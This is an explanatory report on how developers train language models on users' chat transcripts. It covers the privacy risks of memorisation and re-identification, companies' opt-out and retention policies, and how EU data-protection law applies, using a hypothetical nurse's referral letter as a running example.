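# Training language models on user conversations: the privacy limits, and how well anonymisation and filtering work

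## Chat transcripts as training data and the ways they can expose people

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train new language models partly on people's conversations with current ones. A chat transcript is the stored record of such a conversation, including uploaded files where the company keeps them. People type medical histories, work documents and family quarrels into chatbots, so transcripts hold a great deal of personal data, meaning any information relating to a person who is or could be identified, by name or otherwise. A model trained on transcripts may later reproduce parts of them, and other people can read the stored transcripts. Developers try to reduce both risks by filtering the text and removing names, but how well that works depends a good deal on how a transcript gets into a model.

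### How a conversation gets into a model

A large language model generates text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. In pretraining, a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to improve those predictions across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller and more carefully chosen data to make the model behave as an assistant. Developers can use chat transcripts at either stage.

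The crudest way to train on transcripts is further pretraining, in which the model learns to predict all of the text, including the user's words. Meta appears to have used chats in pretraining. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page for one of Meta's models, lists "people's interactions with Meta AI" among the training data, alongside a count of about 40 trillion tokens, which only makes sense for pretraining.

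Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example conversations, teaching it to predict the assistant's replies. The user's message is usually masked, which means the model uses it as context but isn't trained to predict it. A detail the user typed therefore matters most when the assistant repeats it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) examines how this masking affects what a model retains. In one of its tasks, the user pastes in a rough email and the assistant returns a polished version.

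Transcripts can also enter training through ratings. A user presses thumbs up, or a paid annotator ranks two replies, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes new replies to prompts from old transcripts, and training pushes it towards those that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot learns from its own replies at this stage, but they may copy details from the prompts.

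Human reviewers can also write new training examples. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve its models.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combined the post-training methods for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company logged millions of conversations, ran privacy checks for high-risk identifiers and reduced the number of near-identical prompts. Annotators then read the conversation so far, ranked pairs of replies and rewrote bad ones. Meta used the rankings to train a reward model. For each user prompt, a candidate model wrote several replies, and the best-scoring one became a fine-tuning example if its score cleared a threshold. The last stage was reinforcement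 learning on prompts where the current model scored badly or unevenly. A single user message could therefore be read by an annotator and then influence the model at several stages of training.

Few companies describe their pipelines in this much detail. In the EU, providers must at least disclose whether they trained on user interactions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered "No" for interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other services, naming ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI dated the summary one day before the model's release, when the model had no public users. Conversations that people had with earlier models through ChatGPT come under the "Yes", subject to opt-outs.

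### Why developers want real conversations

Developers explain in general terms why they train on user conversations. OpenAI writes in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that user content makes its models more accurate and better at solving people's specific problems. Anthropic writes in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the data would improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and make detection of harmful use more accurate.

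Two recent studies put numbers on the gain, both with WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a user's next message often reveals what was wrong with the last reply. If someone asks for yes or no and gets a sentence, the complaint that follows points at the surplus words. Their method computes the probability of each token in the original reply twice, once from the conversation up to that point ($x$) and once with the user's follow-up message ($o$) added:

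$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the token $y_i$, given the earlier tokens in the reply. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, and nobody has to label anything. After training on 14,000 conversations, the small open model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an automatic judge compares answers from two models. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard maths and coding prompts.

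Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that about 27% of user messages in WildChat retry a request and give feedback on the previous reply. They had a Llama model rewrite its replies using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. An automatic judge preferred Llama's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. A control version that rewrote the replies without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on what users said about the answers. Noise was also a serious problem, and the gain nearly vanished without a quality filter. Ten human participants favoured the model trained with feedback over the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons.

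In one side experiment, training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on about the same amount of data from 10 people. This matters for privacy because a developer seemingly cannot get the same benefit from a few talkative volunteers. The experiment leaves open whether a thousand paid volunteers would be enough.

Training on user conversations improves models, but unevenly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The main comparisons in the two WildChat studies are of a model before and after training, so it is also unclear how much of the gain could be achieved with invented conversations.

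How recent the chats are also seems to matter. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest model's users and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts increased use among active users by 10.6% relative to the other. This measures engagement, and people may use a companion chatbot more without being better served by it. Still, the result explains why a company would want a steady supply of new chats rather than one old archive.

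### A nurse's letter

Suppose a nurse pastes a draft referral letter into a chatbot and asks for help with the wording. The letter is about a patient named Joan Petrie, telephone 555-0142, who has epilepsy, lives in the town of Harlow Bend (population 900) and works at the sawmill there. The chatbot returns a tidier letter that repeats her name, diagnosis and employer.

The name and the phone number are identifiers, text that points directly to a person. Engineers often call them PII, for personally identifiable information. The epilepsy is a sensitive detail, a fact that could harm or embarrass someone if known, even without a name attached. The town and the employer are harder to classify. Thousands of people work in sawmills, but Harlow Bend has only one sawmill, and probably only one person there has epilepsy. Software that looks for names and numbers would catch the identifiers but could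 easily miss that the town, employer and epilepsy together identify her.

The nurse in this transcript has an account, accepted the terms of service and can change a setting. The patient, Joan Petrie, agreed to nothing, has no setting to change and may never learn that the conversation took place. *Position*, a survey of privacy incidents involving language models (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), lists only the user as the victim when whole transcripts leak, although in a case like this one the patient has more to lose.

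### Four kinds of exposure

The first danger is that a model trained on the letter may reproduce part of it for a stranger. Training can set the numbers that make up the model so that, after the words "Joan Petrie, telephone", the correct digits become far more probable than any others. This can happen even though, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* correctly states, models keep no literal copies of their training data. OpenAI itself removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data, which implies that models can repeat it.

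Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training content, beyond the general patterns in it. For example, a model has memorised a phone number if it has learned that the number follows a particular name, rather than only that some phone number tends to follow the word "telephone". Extraction means recovering memorised content by querying the model, for instance by typing the opening of a memorised letter and letting the model continue. Memorised text may never be extracted, but an ordinary user can also come across it by accident. To measure memorisation, researchers plant canaries in the training data, which are invented secrets such as a made-up phone number, and check how highly the trained model ranks the planted number among all possible ones. They call the resulting score exposure.

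Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have overrated this danger for pretraining, where a model typically sees a large and varied body of text very few times. They take it more seriously for fine-tuning, which uses smaller datasets, repeats them more often and comes later, so the model has less time to forget what it learned. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments. If they are right, chats are at greater risk than web pages, because so many of the ways chats reach a model involve post-training.

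Someone may also be able to tell that a particular person's data was in the training set, even if the model never reproduces any of it. This is called membership inference. An attacker who already has a copy of the nurse's letter could test whether the model predicts its wording unusually well. With a general chatbot, a positive result reveals little more than that somebody pasted in the letter. But if a hospital had fine-tuned a model only on conversations about patients with epilepsy, learning that a patient's data was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

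Stored transcripts can expose people even if no model is trained on them. OpenAI allows authorised staff to open consumer chats for purposes including support, legal matters and model improvement, and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Intruders can copy a badly secured database, and courts can use chats as evidence or order a company to preserve them. Training increases this risk even if the model memorises nothing, because it gives companies a reason to keep chats. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

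Finally, a reader may work out who is speaking or being spoken about from text that no longer contains any names, which is called re-identification. If the company replaces "Joan Petrie" with "Patient A" and deletes the phone number, a reviewer who grew up near Harlow Bend may still recognise her. Replacing identifiers with stand-ins is called pseudonymisation when additional information can still reveal the person. The text is anonymised only if nobody can identify her any longer by means they are reasonably likely to use. Companies and researchers do not always distinguish between the two terms. Few studies have examined this kind of inference. In Mireshghallah and Li's count of 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025, 92% dealt with leakage of training data or direct leakage of chats. The remaining 8% covered three problems, one of which was inferring facts about people from indirect clues.

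### Safeguards, in the order the data meets them

A developer can avoid training on the originals by using synthetic conversations, which a model writes to stand in for real ones, or by drawing only aggregate summaries from the chats. If the transcripts themselves are to go into training, the usual safeguards come in roughly this order:

1. The user opts out, and the company leaves later conversations out of training.
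2. The company unlinks the chat from the account, as Anthropic describes in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*; names inside the text stay where they are.
3. The company drops whole chats that look too risky to use, for example those about a patient.
4. Redaction software finds identifiers in the remaining text and masks, deletes or replaces them.
5. Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text, because repetition makes memorisation likelier.
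6. The training method restricts what the model can absorb, most formally through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person can change the result.
7. The finished model refuses requests for private information, a habit that both OpenAI and Anthropic try to train into their models.

A safeguard's place in this order determines what it can protect. Redaction can help against both a curious reviewer and memorisation, if the reviewer sees the redacted copy. Differential privacy and refusals apply only to the model, so an intruder who copies the nurse's original letter from storage will find Joan Petrie's name in it, however carefully the company trained the model.

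## What companies say they do with chats, and what opting out changes

The opt-out is the first of these safeguards and the one users control most directly. The company still decides whether to offer it, what the default setting is, and which conversations it covers.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what six large US developers tell users about what they do with chats: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened new accounts to collect what each chatbot showed them during sign-up. That gave 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They coded the text by hand and checked one another's work. Most of their categories came from California's consumer privacy law, which binds all six companies when they serve Californians.

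King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, where Amazon tells users that it may review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Other companies wrote that they "may" use chats, which the researchers took to mean that they do, unless a company ruled it out. OpenAI's EU disclosure and the paper on Meta's AI characters confirm that reading for those two companies.

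The table gives the position in May 2025 as King and colleagues found it, with Anthropic's change of September 2025 included.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Chats of users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Only a notice in the product | None described | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No accounts under 18 |
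| Google | Yes | Yes, but hard to find | No | Used if the teenager opts in |
| Meta | Yes | None described | Yes | Probably used |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Not used |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably used |

The column on teenagers is the weakest. King and colleagues count four companies that appear to train on children's chats, but they inferred this for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies accepted users aged 13 and over and announced no separate treatment for them. Amazon accepts teenagers according to the paper's text but turns them away according to its table. The text and table also differ on whether Google offers a clear way to opt out.

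"No" in the retention column also needs a qualification. All six companies appeared to keep at least some chats with no end date, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users could change that to three or 36 months. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for three years, disconnected from the user's account. Meta's only promise was to keep information no longer than it needed to.

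### What they remove before training

The privacy of Joan Petrie, the patient in the nurse's letter, depends heavily on what the company removes from a chat before training on it. Only Microsoft described this in any detail. It listed names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, device and account identifiers, and "sensitive personal data". If the process works as described, it would remove her name and number, and perhaps the mention of epilepsy. But the list doesn't obviously cover the mention of a sawmill in a town of 900 people, which could help identify her.

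OpenAI and Anthropic said more loosely that they may use de-identified data, and Amazon, Google and Meta made no such statement. King and colleagues did not treat silence as proof that a company removes nothing, and OpenAI's case supports their caution. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the findings of a three-year investigation by four Canadian privacy regulators into how OpenAI built GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI told the regulators that it had used only a subset of chats, separated them from user accounts and run an outside company's filter over them to remove certain identifiers. It had also told its reviewers to exclude anything that might contain personal information.

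The regulators accepted that these steps had reduced the amount of personal data in the training set. But the filter looked for specific identifiers, so it did not remove the opinions and characteristics of users and other people. Some of what remained could reveal a person's health, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

OpenAI has since become more open about filtering. By August 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling consumers that it separates and filters identifying information before it trains on their conversations, and it has built its own redaction model to do this. It does not try to remove all personal information, and it told the Canadian regulators that complete removal was neither feasible nor desirable, because a model has to learn how personal information fits into a sentence.

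### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic, unlike the other five companies, trained on users' conversations with Claude only if they had explicitly opted in. That August, it announced that it would train on conversations unless users opted out. A footnote in King and colleagues' paper wrongly describes this as a move from opt-out to opt-in. The main text describes it correctly, as does Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*.

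The Stanford article is a little unfair to call this a "quiet change" to the terms. Anthropic announced it publicly and required existing users to make a choice before they could keep using Claude, although it had preset the training switch to "on". The new terms applied to the free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts. They did not apply to business, government or education plans, or to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Old chats were not used for training unless the user reopened them.

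The same change introduced a five-year retention period for users who allow training, compared with 30 days for everyone else. Anthropic said that models take years to develop and that consistent data over that time helps. Users therefore can't allow training without also agreeing to longer storage, though someone who doesn't mind contributing to a model may still mind a company keeping their conversations for five years.

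Anthropic said that it used automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. It did not say which kinds of data the tools look for or how often they miss it, so a user deciding whether to opt out could not tell whether the tools would catch a diagnosis or only a card number.

### The defaults in late 2026

In September 2026, ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use conversations for training and let users change settings to limit this. In its December 2026 help pages, OpenAI lists prompts, replies, images and files among the material it may use, depending on the user's settings.

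Users give up more to opt out on some services than on others. Microsoft's Copilot has separate switches for training on text and on voice, according to a how-to guide on the site techyes. Gemini users have to turn off their chat history to keep their conversations out of training, according to the same guide. ChatGPT worked that way too until OpenAI separated the two settings in April 2024.

Coding tools can expose more data than chats, and their settings are harder to follow. A coding assistant may read a whole project folder, which might contain a customer list that the programmer never typed into a chat. In OpenAI's Codex, the ordinary opt-out covers the user's tasks, but a separate control in the Codex settings governs training on "full environments", presumably the files and software that the tool works with. OpenAI says that changing the setting in ChatGPT or filing a request in the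 privacy portal does not affect this separate control.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, trains on what individual subscribers send to its Copilot coding assistant unless they opt out, according to the software vendor Septim Labs. This covers code that Copilot sends to the model during a session, but not code that is only stored in a private repository. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool could find only a setting for telemetry (automatic usage reports). Another user replied that turning off telemetry was the opt-out. Forum posts are poor evidence of Google's policy, but if that answer is right, users could see the training opt-out without recognising it.

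### Consumer and business accounts

King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training by default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or ChatGPT for Healthcare, or from its API, unless the organisation chooses to share it. King and colleagues object that this creates two tiers of privacy, because consumers have to ask for the protection that paying organisations get by default, if they can get it at all.

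Joan Petrie's protection depends on which account the nurse is logged in to. If the hospital provides ChatGPT for Healthcare and the nurse pastes the letter there, OpenAI doesn't train on it unless the hospital has agreed to that. If she pastes it into her personal account, OpenAI may train on it unless she has opted out.

In a business account, the organisation decides whether to share data for training, and the people typing might have chosen differently. OpenAI says companies that use its API can agree to share inputs and outputs for a single project or for the whole organisation. If a shop built a customer service bot on the API and agreed to share, its customers' messages could end up in OpenAI's training data, even if those customers had never used ChatGPT.

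### What an opt-out leaves out

Suppose the nurse opts out a week after pasting in the letter. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, so it wouldn't cover this one. She could also delete the chat. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already "de-identified and disassociated" them from the account. Separating chats from accounts protects users from being looked up by name, but it also means they can no longer have those chats deleted, probably because the company can't tell whose they were. OpenAI sets no fixed date for deleting the training copy. It keeps information in training data for as long as it considers reasonably necessary, subject to periodic review.

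Anthropic's 2025 terms gave users more control over past chats. If a user switched training off, Anthropic would leave both stored and new chats out of future training runs. It would not remove stored chats from training already under way or from finished models. King and colleagues note more generally that a company may delete a chat but keep using a model that learned from it.

Ratings are an exception to the opt-out that users could easily miss. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, not just the reply they rated. A rating is of little use to a developer without the conversation around it, but a nurse who marks down a clumsy sentence might not expect to let OpenAI train on the patient's letter. OpenAI explains the exception in its help centre. On the page with the same title on its main website, updated in March 2026,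 it says that new conversations will not be used for training after an opt-out, without mentioning the exception.

Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made the same exception for feedback and another for chats flagged for safety review, which the company could use for safety research and to improve its detection of harmful content. Users can't choose whether their chats are flagged. At OpenAI, opting out stops staff and contractors from opening chats to improve models, but they can still open them for other purposes, such as investigating abuse.

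ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid some of these problems. OpenAI does not train on them but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting. However, a company cannot guarantee that it will delete chats on schedule. During the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output, including output from private chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge lifted the order in October 2025 (Willison, 2025), but logs already saved under it remained accessible.

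Third parties like Joan Petrie have none of these controls and depend on the person typing to think of them and opt out. In some countries, she could object to OpenAI's use of her data or ask it to remove her details from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI asks for specifics with these requests, such as web addresses or examples of what the model wrote about the person. She would first have to suspect that a model had been trained on information about her, and then probably find that information in its answers.

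### How many people opt out

Hardly anyone seems to have opted out in ChatGPT's first year. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that only a "negligible" number of its users in Canada had done so by October 2023, but gave no figure. It had several million monthly users there by January 2024.

The regulators warned against concluding that everyone else was happy to take part. Many users did not know about the training, so they had no reason to look for a way to opt out. ChatGPT showed its notice about training only once, when a person created an account. The opt-out setting arrived in April 2023, five months after launch, and until April 2024 anyone who used it lost their chat history. People could opt out and keep their history by filing a separate request, if they knew about it. The regulators also mention that some people using ChatGPT on their phones without an account had no opt-out setting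 until November 2025. That defect cannot help explain the October 2023 figure, because OpenAI only began to allow use without an account in April 2024.

The number could be quite different by now, because the switch is easier to use and training on chats has become a matter of public argument. For a rough sense of scale, OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), and had about 700 million users by August 2025. Asking a company to delete data is a bigger step than turning off a switch, so the share of people who opt out of training may well be higher than the share who request deletion.

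Research on defaults gives a reason to expect few people to opt out. King and colleagues cite work by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein which found that most people leave a default alone, especially when they can't see its effects on the screen. Switching training off doesn't change the answer a user gets. King and colleagues also believe that OpenAI's label for the switch, "Improve the model for everyone", makes people feel guilty about turning it off. They did not test that on users, so it has much less support than the general finding about defaults.

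When few users opt out, the setting changes little about the overall makeup of a training set. It protects the people who use it, who are probably better informed than most, but nearly all the remaining data depends on filtering for privacy.

### Complaints that the switch turned itself back on

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users reported that they had opted out of training on their chats and later found the setting on again. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI, describes a thread on the forum Hacker News that collected these reports. The person who started the thread had noted when they switched the setting off. Another user had turned it off the week before and found it back on that morning, and a third noticed the change after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Several people, notably in the EU, replied that theirs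 had stayed off for months or years.

An OpenAI employee answered in the thread that the company takes great care over privacy and goes beyond its legal obligations, but did not explain the reports. In a related complaint, the developer Edoardo Contente had argued that having separate switches in the app and the privacy portal made it look as though OpenAI might ignore users who found only one. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that either switch was enough.

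The reports that the switch turned back on are hard to assess, because people whose setting had changed had far more reason to post than people whose setting had not, and some may have misremembered or checked a different account. Still, several people described the same thing, and it should not happen. According to OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*, the setting belongs to the account, not the device, so an app update should not affect it. A bug seems at least as likely as a deliberate reset. Either way, conversations held while the switch was on could go into training, and switching it off again would only cover new ones. A dated record of changes to the setting, visible to the user, would settle most such disputes.

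### Policy and practice

All of this evidence comes from what companies write, what they tell regulators and what users notice on their screens. None of it shows which conversations went into a particular model. King told ABC News that once a company takes data for training, outsiders don't really know what it removes or how it cleans the rest.

Even users with a strong reason to ask may not get a full answer. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been putting drafts of their work on the equations of fluid motion into OpenAI's Codex. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about those equations. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained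 on their sessions. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

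The two statements are compatible because the denial covers one person, one product and two months, whereas the earlier admission covers both mathematicians, all of OpenAI's products and any period. OpenAI may be certain about the recent prompts because it collected its training data before they were written. It may be unable to check older chats if it has cut the link between the chats and the account. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, has made a sharper complaint about a different proof. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*, he says that OpenAI gave him a misleading answer about whether it had trained on his chats.

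Regulators can ask for more than users can, but the Canadian offices did not see the data either. They interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT in their own laboratory. When they asked to examine OpenAI's systems, the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns. It later sent them the results of its own tests of a new redaction tool. The federal commissioner accepted that the tool and OpenAI's other measures could together significantly reduce the risk. The commissioner treated the complaint about user chats as conditionally resolved, on the understanding that OpenAI would keep those measures working.

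## What the law requires before chats are used for training

In the European Union, a company that trains a model on chats needs a legal justification for using the personal data in them, so it offers opt-outs there partly because the law requires them. The United States has no general federal privacy law. California gives its residents some privacy rights, and federal regulators act mainly against companies that mislead people. Chinese law relies mostly on consent.

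### What European law asks of a developer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, including to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company must say why it is collecting data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If someone pastes a letter into a chatbot to improve it, training a later model on that letter is a separate purpose, so the developer must announce it in advance or show that the two purposes are compatible. Under the principle of data minimisation, the company may use only the personal data it needs for the purpose.

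Every use of personal data also needs one of six legal grounds, and the realistic ones for training on chats are consent and legitimate interest. Consent has to be an active choice. In 2019 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count. A training setting that is on by default therefore isn't consent, so companies that train by default have to rely on legitimate interest. That ground lets them use data without asking if they have a good enough reason and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

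People can object when a company relies on legitimate interest to use their data. They have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A company that offers an opt-out switch goes further than this, because users don't have to give a reason. People can also demand that a company erase their data in some circumstances, for example after a successful objection or if the company used the data unlawfully.

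The rules are much stricter for data about health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies may not use such data unless a specific exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole batch of mixed data if it contains even one sensitive item and the company can't separate the items when it collects them. Read literally, this means the ban would cover almost any unfiltered archive of chats.

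### The test for legitimate interest

National privacy regulators in the EU coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB adopted its main guidance on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The opinion is not binding law, but regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of it. It sets out a three-step test.

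The developer must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This condition is easy to meet, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest.

The developer must next show that using personal data is necessary. If it could achieve the same thing with a model that involves no personal data, the legal ground fails. A chatbot company would have to explain why anonymised or invented conversations would not work as well. The two WildChat studies do not settle whether they would.

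Finally, the regulator weighs the company's interest against those of the people whose data is used. A lot depends on what those people could reasonably expect, and the EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy doesn't prove they expected their data to be used to train a model. It also cites the Court of Justice's doubts, in the same Meta case, that "product improvement" could justify using people's data on a very large scale when they didn't expect it. Chatbot companies usually give product improvement as their reason for training on chats.

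A company can shift the balance in its favour by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires. The EDPB suggests an unconditional opt-out before training starts, a waiting period between collecting data and using it, and a way to report personal data that the model has repeated. It also suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, which it considers especially suitable for language models. Realistic fake names would probably answer most of OpenAI's objection that models need to learn how personal information fits into a sentence.

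The EDPB sets no numerical thresholds for any of this, so two national regulators could apply the same test to the same chatbot and reach different conclusions.

### Whether a model itself contains personal data

The GDPR applies to storing, sharing and running a finished model only if the model holds personal data. It covers what people type into the model either way.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if both the chance of extracting someone's personal data directly from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are insignificant. This must hold for every person in the training data and against all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider what a person could do with the weights themselves, so a filter on the chatbot's answers isn't enough. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test.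 A developer that can't document its claim of anonymity may be in breach for that reason alone.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken a very different view five months earlier. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), argued that language models store no personal data. A model learns statistical relationships between tokens, and the result, according to the paper, "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). On this view, merely storing a model is not a use of personal data. People could still demand information, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model's weights. Hamburg also concluded that a company could lawfully use a model even if the training had broken the law.

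The EDPB replied, in effect, that the format doesn't matter. Parameters can "absorb" information about a person, and it still relates to that person when only software can decode it. The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the key that makes identification possible, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a given application.

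Hamburg is right that nobody could open the weights and point to a record about Joan Petrie, the patient in the nurse's letter. But under the GDPR, data is personal if someone can identify a person from it by reasonably likely means, and typing a sentence into a chatbot is among the easiest. If her name reliably brought up her phone number, it would be strange to say the model did not contain the number. Researchers have recovered personal data from released models, which makes Hamburg's general claim hard to defend, although a particular model may still pass the EDPB's test. After the EDPB's opinion, Germany's federal commissioner ran a consultation on the question (BfDI, *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, 2025), which closed in August 2025.

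### What happens if the training was unlawful

Regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the training set. If that part alone can't be erased, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB says such orders must be proportionate and that regulators may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Regulators would probably seldom order the erasure of a model with hundreds of millions of users because a small share of its training data was unlawful.

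Unlawful training can affect whether a model may be used later, depending on whether the model still holds personal data. If it does and the same company runs it, running it may be unlawful too, and regulators decide this case by case. Another company that deploys the model must make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it, including whether a court or regulator has found a violation. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect its later operation.

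This gives developers a strong legal reason to prevent memorisation. It also means a company could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep the benefit, though it might be fined.

### The nurse's letter under EU law

Suppose Harlow Bend is in the EU and the nurse used a personal account. The transcript contains data about two people, and the developer would need different legal grounds for different parts of it.

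| Part of the transcript | Ground for training | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's account details and requests | Legitimate interest or the nurse's consent | The nurse |
| Joan Petrie's name, phone number, town and employer, taken on their own | Legitimate interest or her consent | Joan Petrie |
| Her epilepsy, while someone could still identify her | Her explicit consent, since no other exception seems to fit | Joan Petrie, though the ban applies even if she says nothing |
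| A version from which nobody could identify her | None | Nobody |

A name in a referral letter reveals that the person is a patient, so the developer should probably treat the entire letter as health data. The nurse cannot consent on Joan Petrie's behalf. Deleting her name and number would not lift the ban either, because the remaining details could still identify her.

The EDPB defines "first-party data" as data that a developer collects from the person concerned. Joan Petrie's details came from somebody else, which weakens any argument that she expected the company to train on them. In theory she has stronger rights than the nurse, but she is much less likely to be able to use them. The company should normally inform people when it obtains their data indirectly, but there is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and a chatbot company would surely invoke it. If the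 company has cut the link between chats and accounts, it may also be unable to find her letter unless she can supply enough detail to locate it.

The hospital has a separate problem, because one of its employees has sent a patient's records to an outside company, probably without permission.

### The proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that would add an article to the GDPR stating expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The member states initially opposed the article and took an explicit stance against it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe (2026), although the EU's data protection bodies had supported it provided it came with safeguards. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), business groups then asked for the article to be restored, arguing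 that a mention in the law's preamble gave them too little certainty.

On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a position that brought the article back as Article 88 bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and will then have to negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission.

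Critics and more neutral readers disagree about how much the article would change. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, says in *AI* (2026) that companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, even for chats written decades ago. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the article as keeping the balancing test, along with safeguards and a right to object for all AI uses. On that reading, the article mostly puts into law what the EDPB already accepts. Noyb's worry is still reasonable, because regulators might be reluctant to decide the balancing test against a use that legislators had just named as legitimate.

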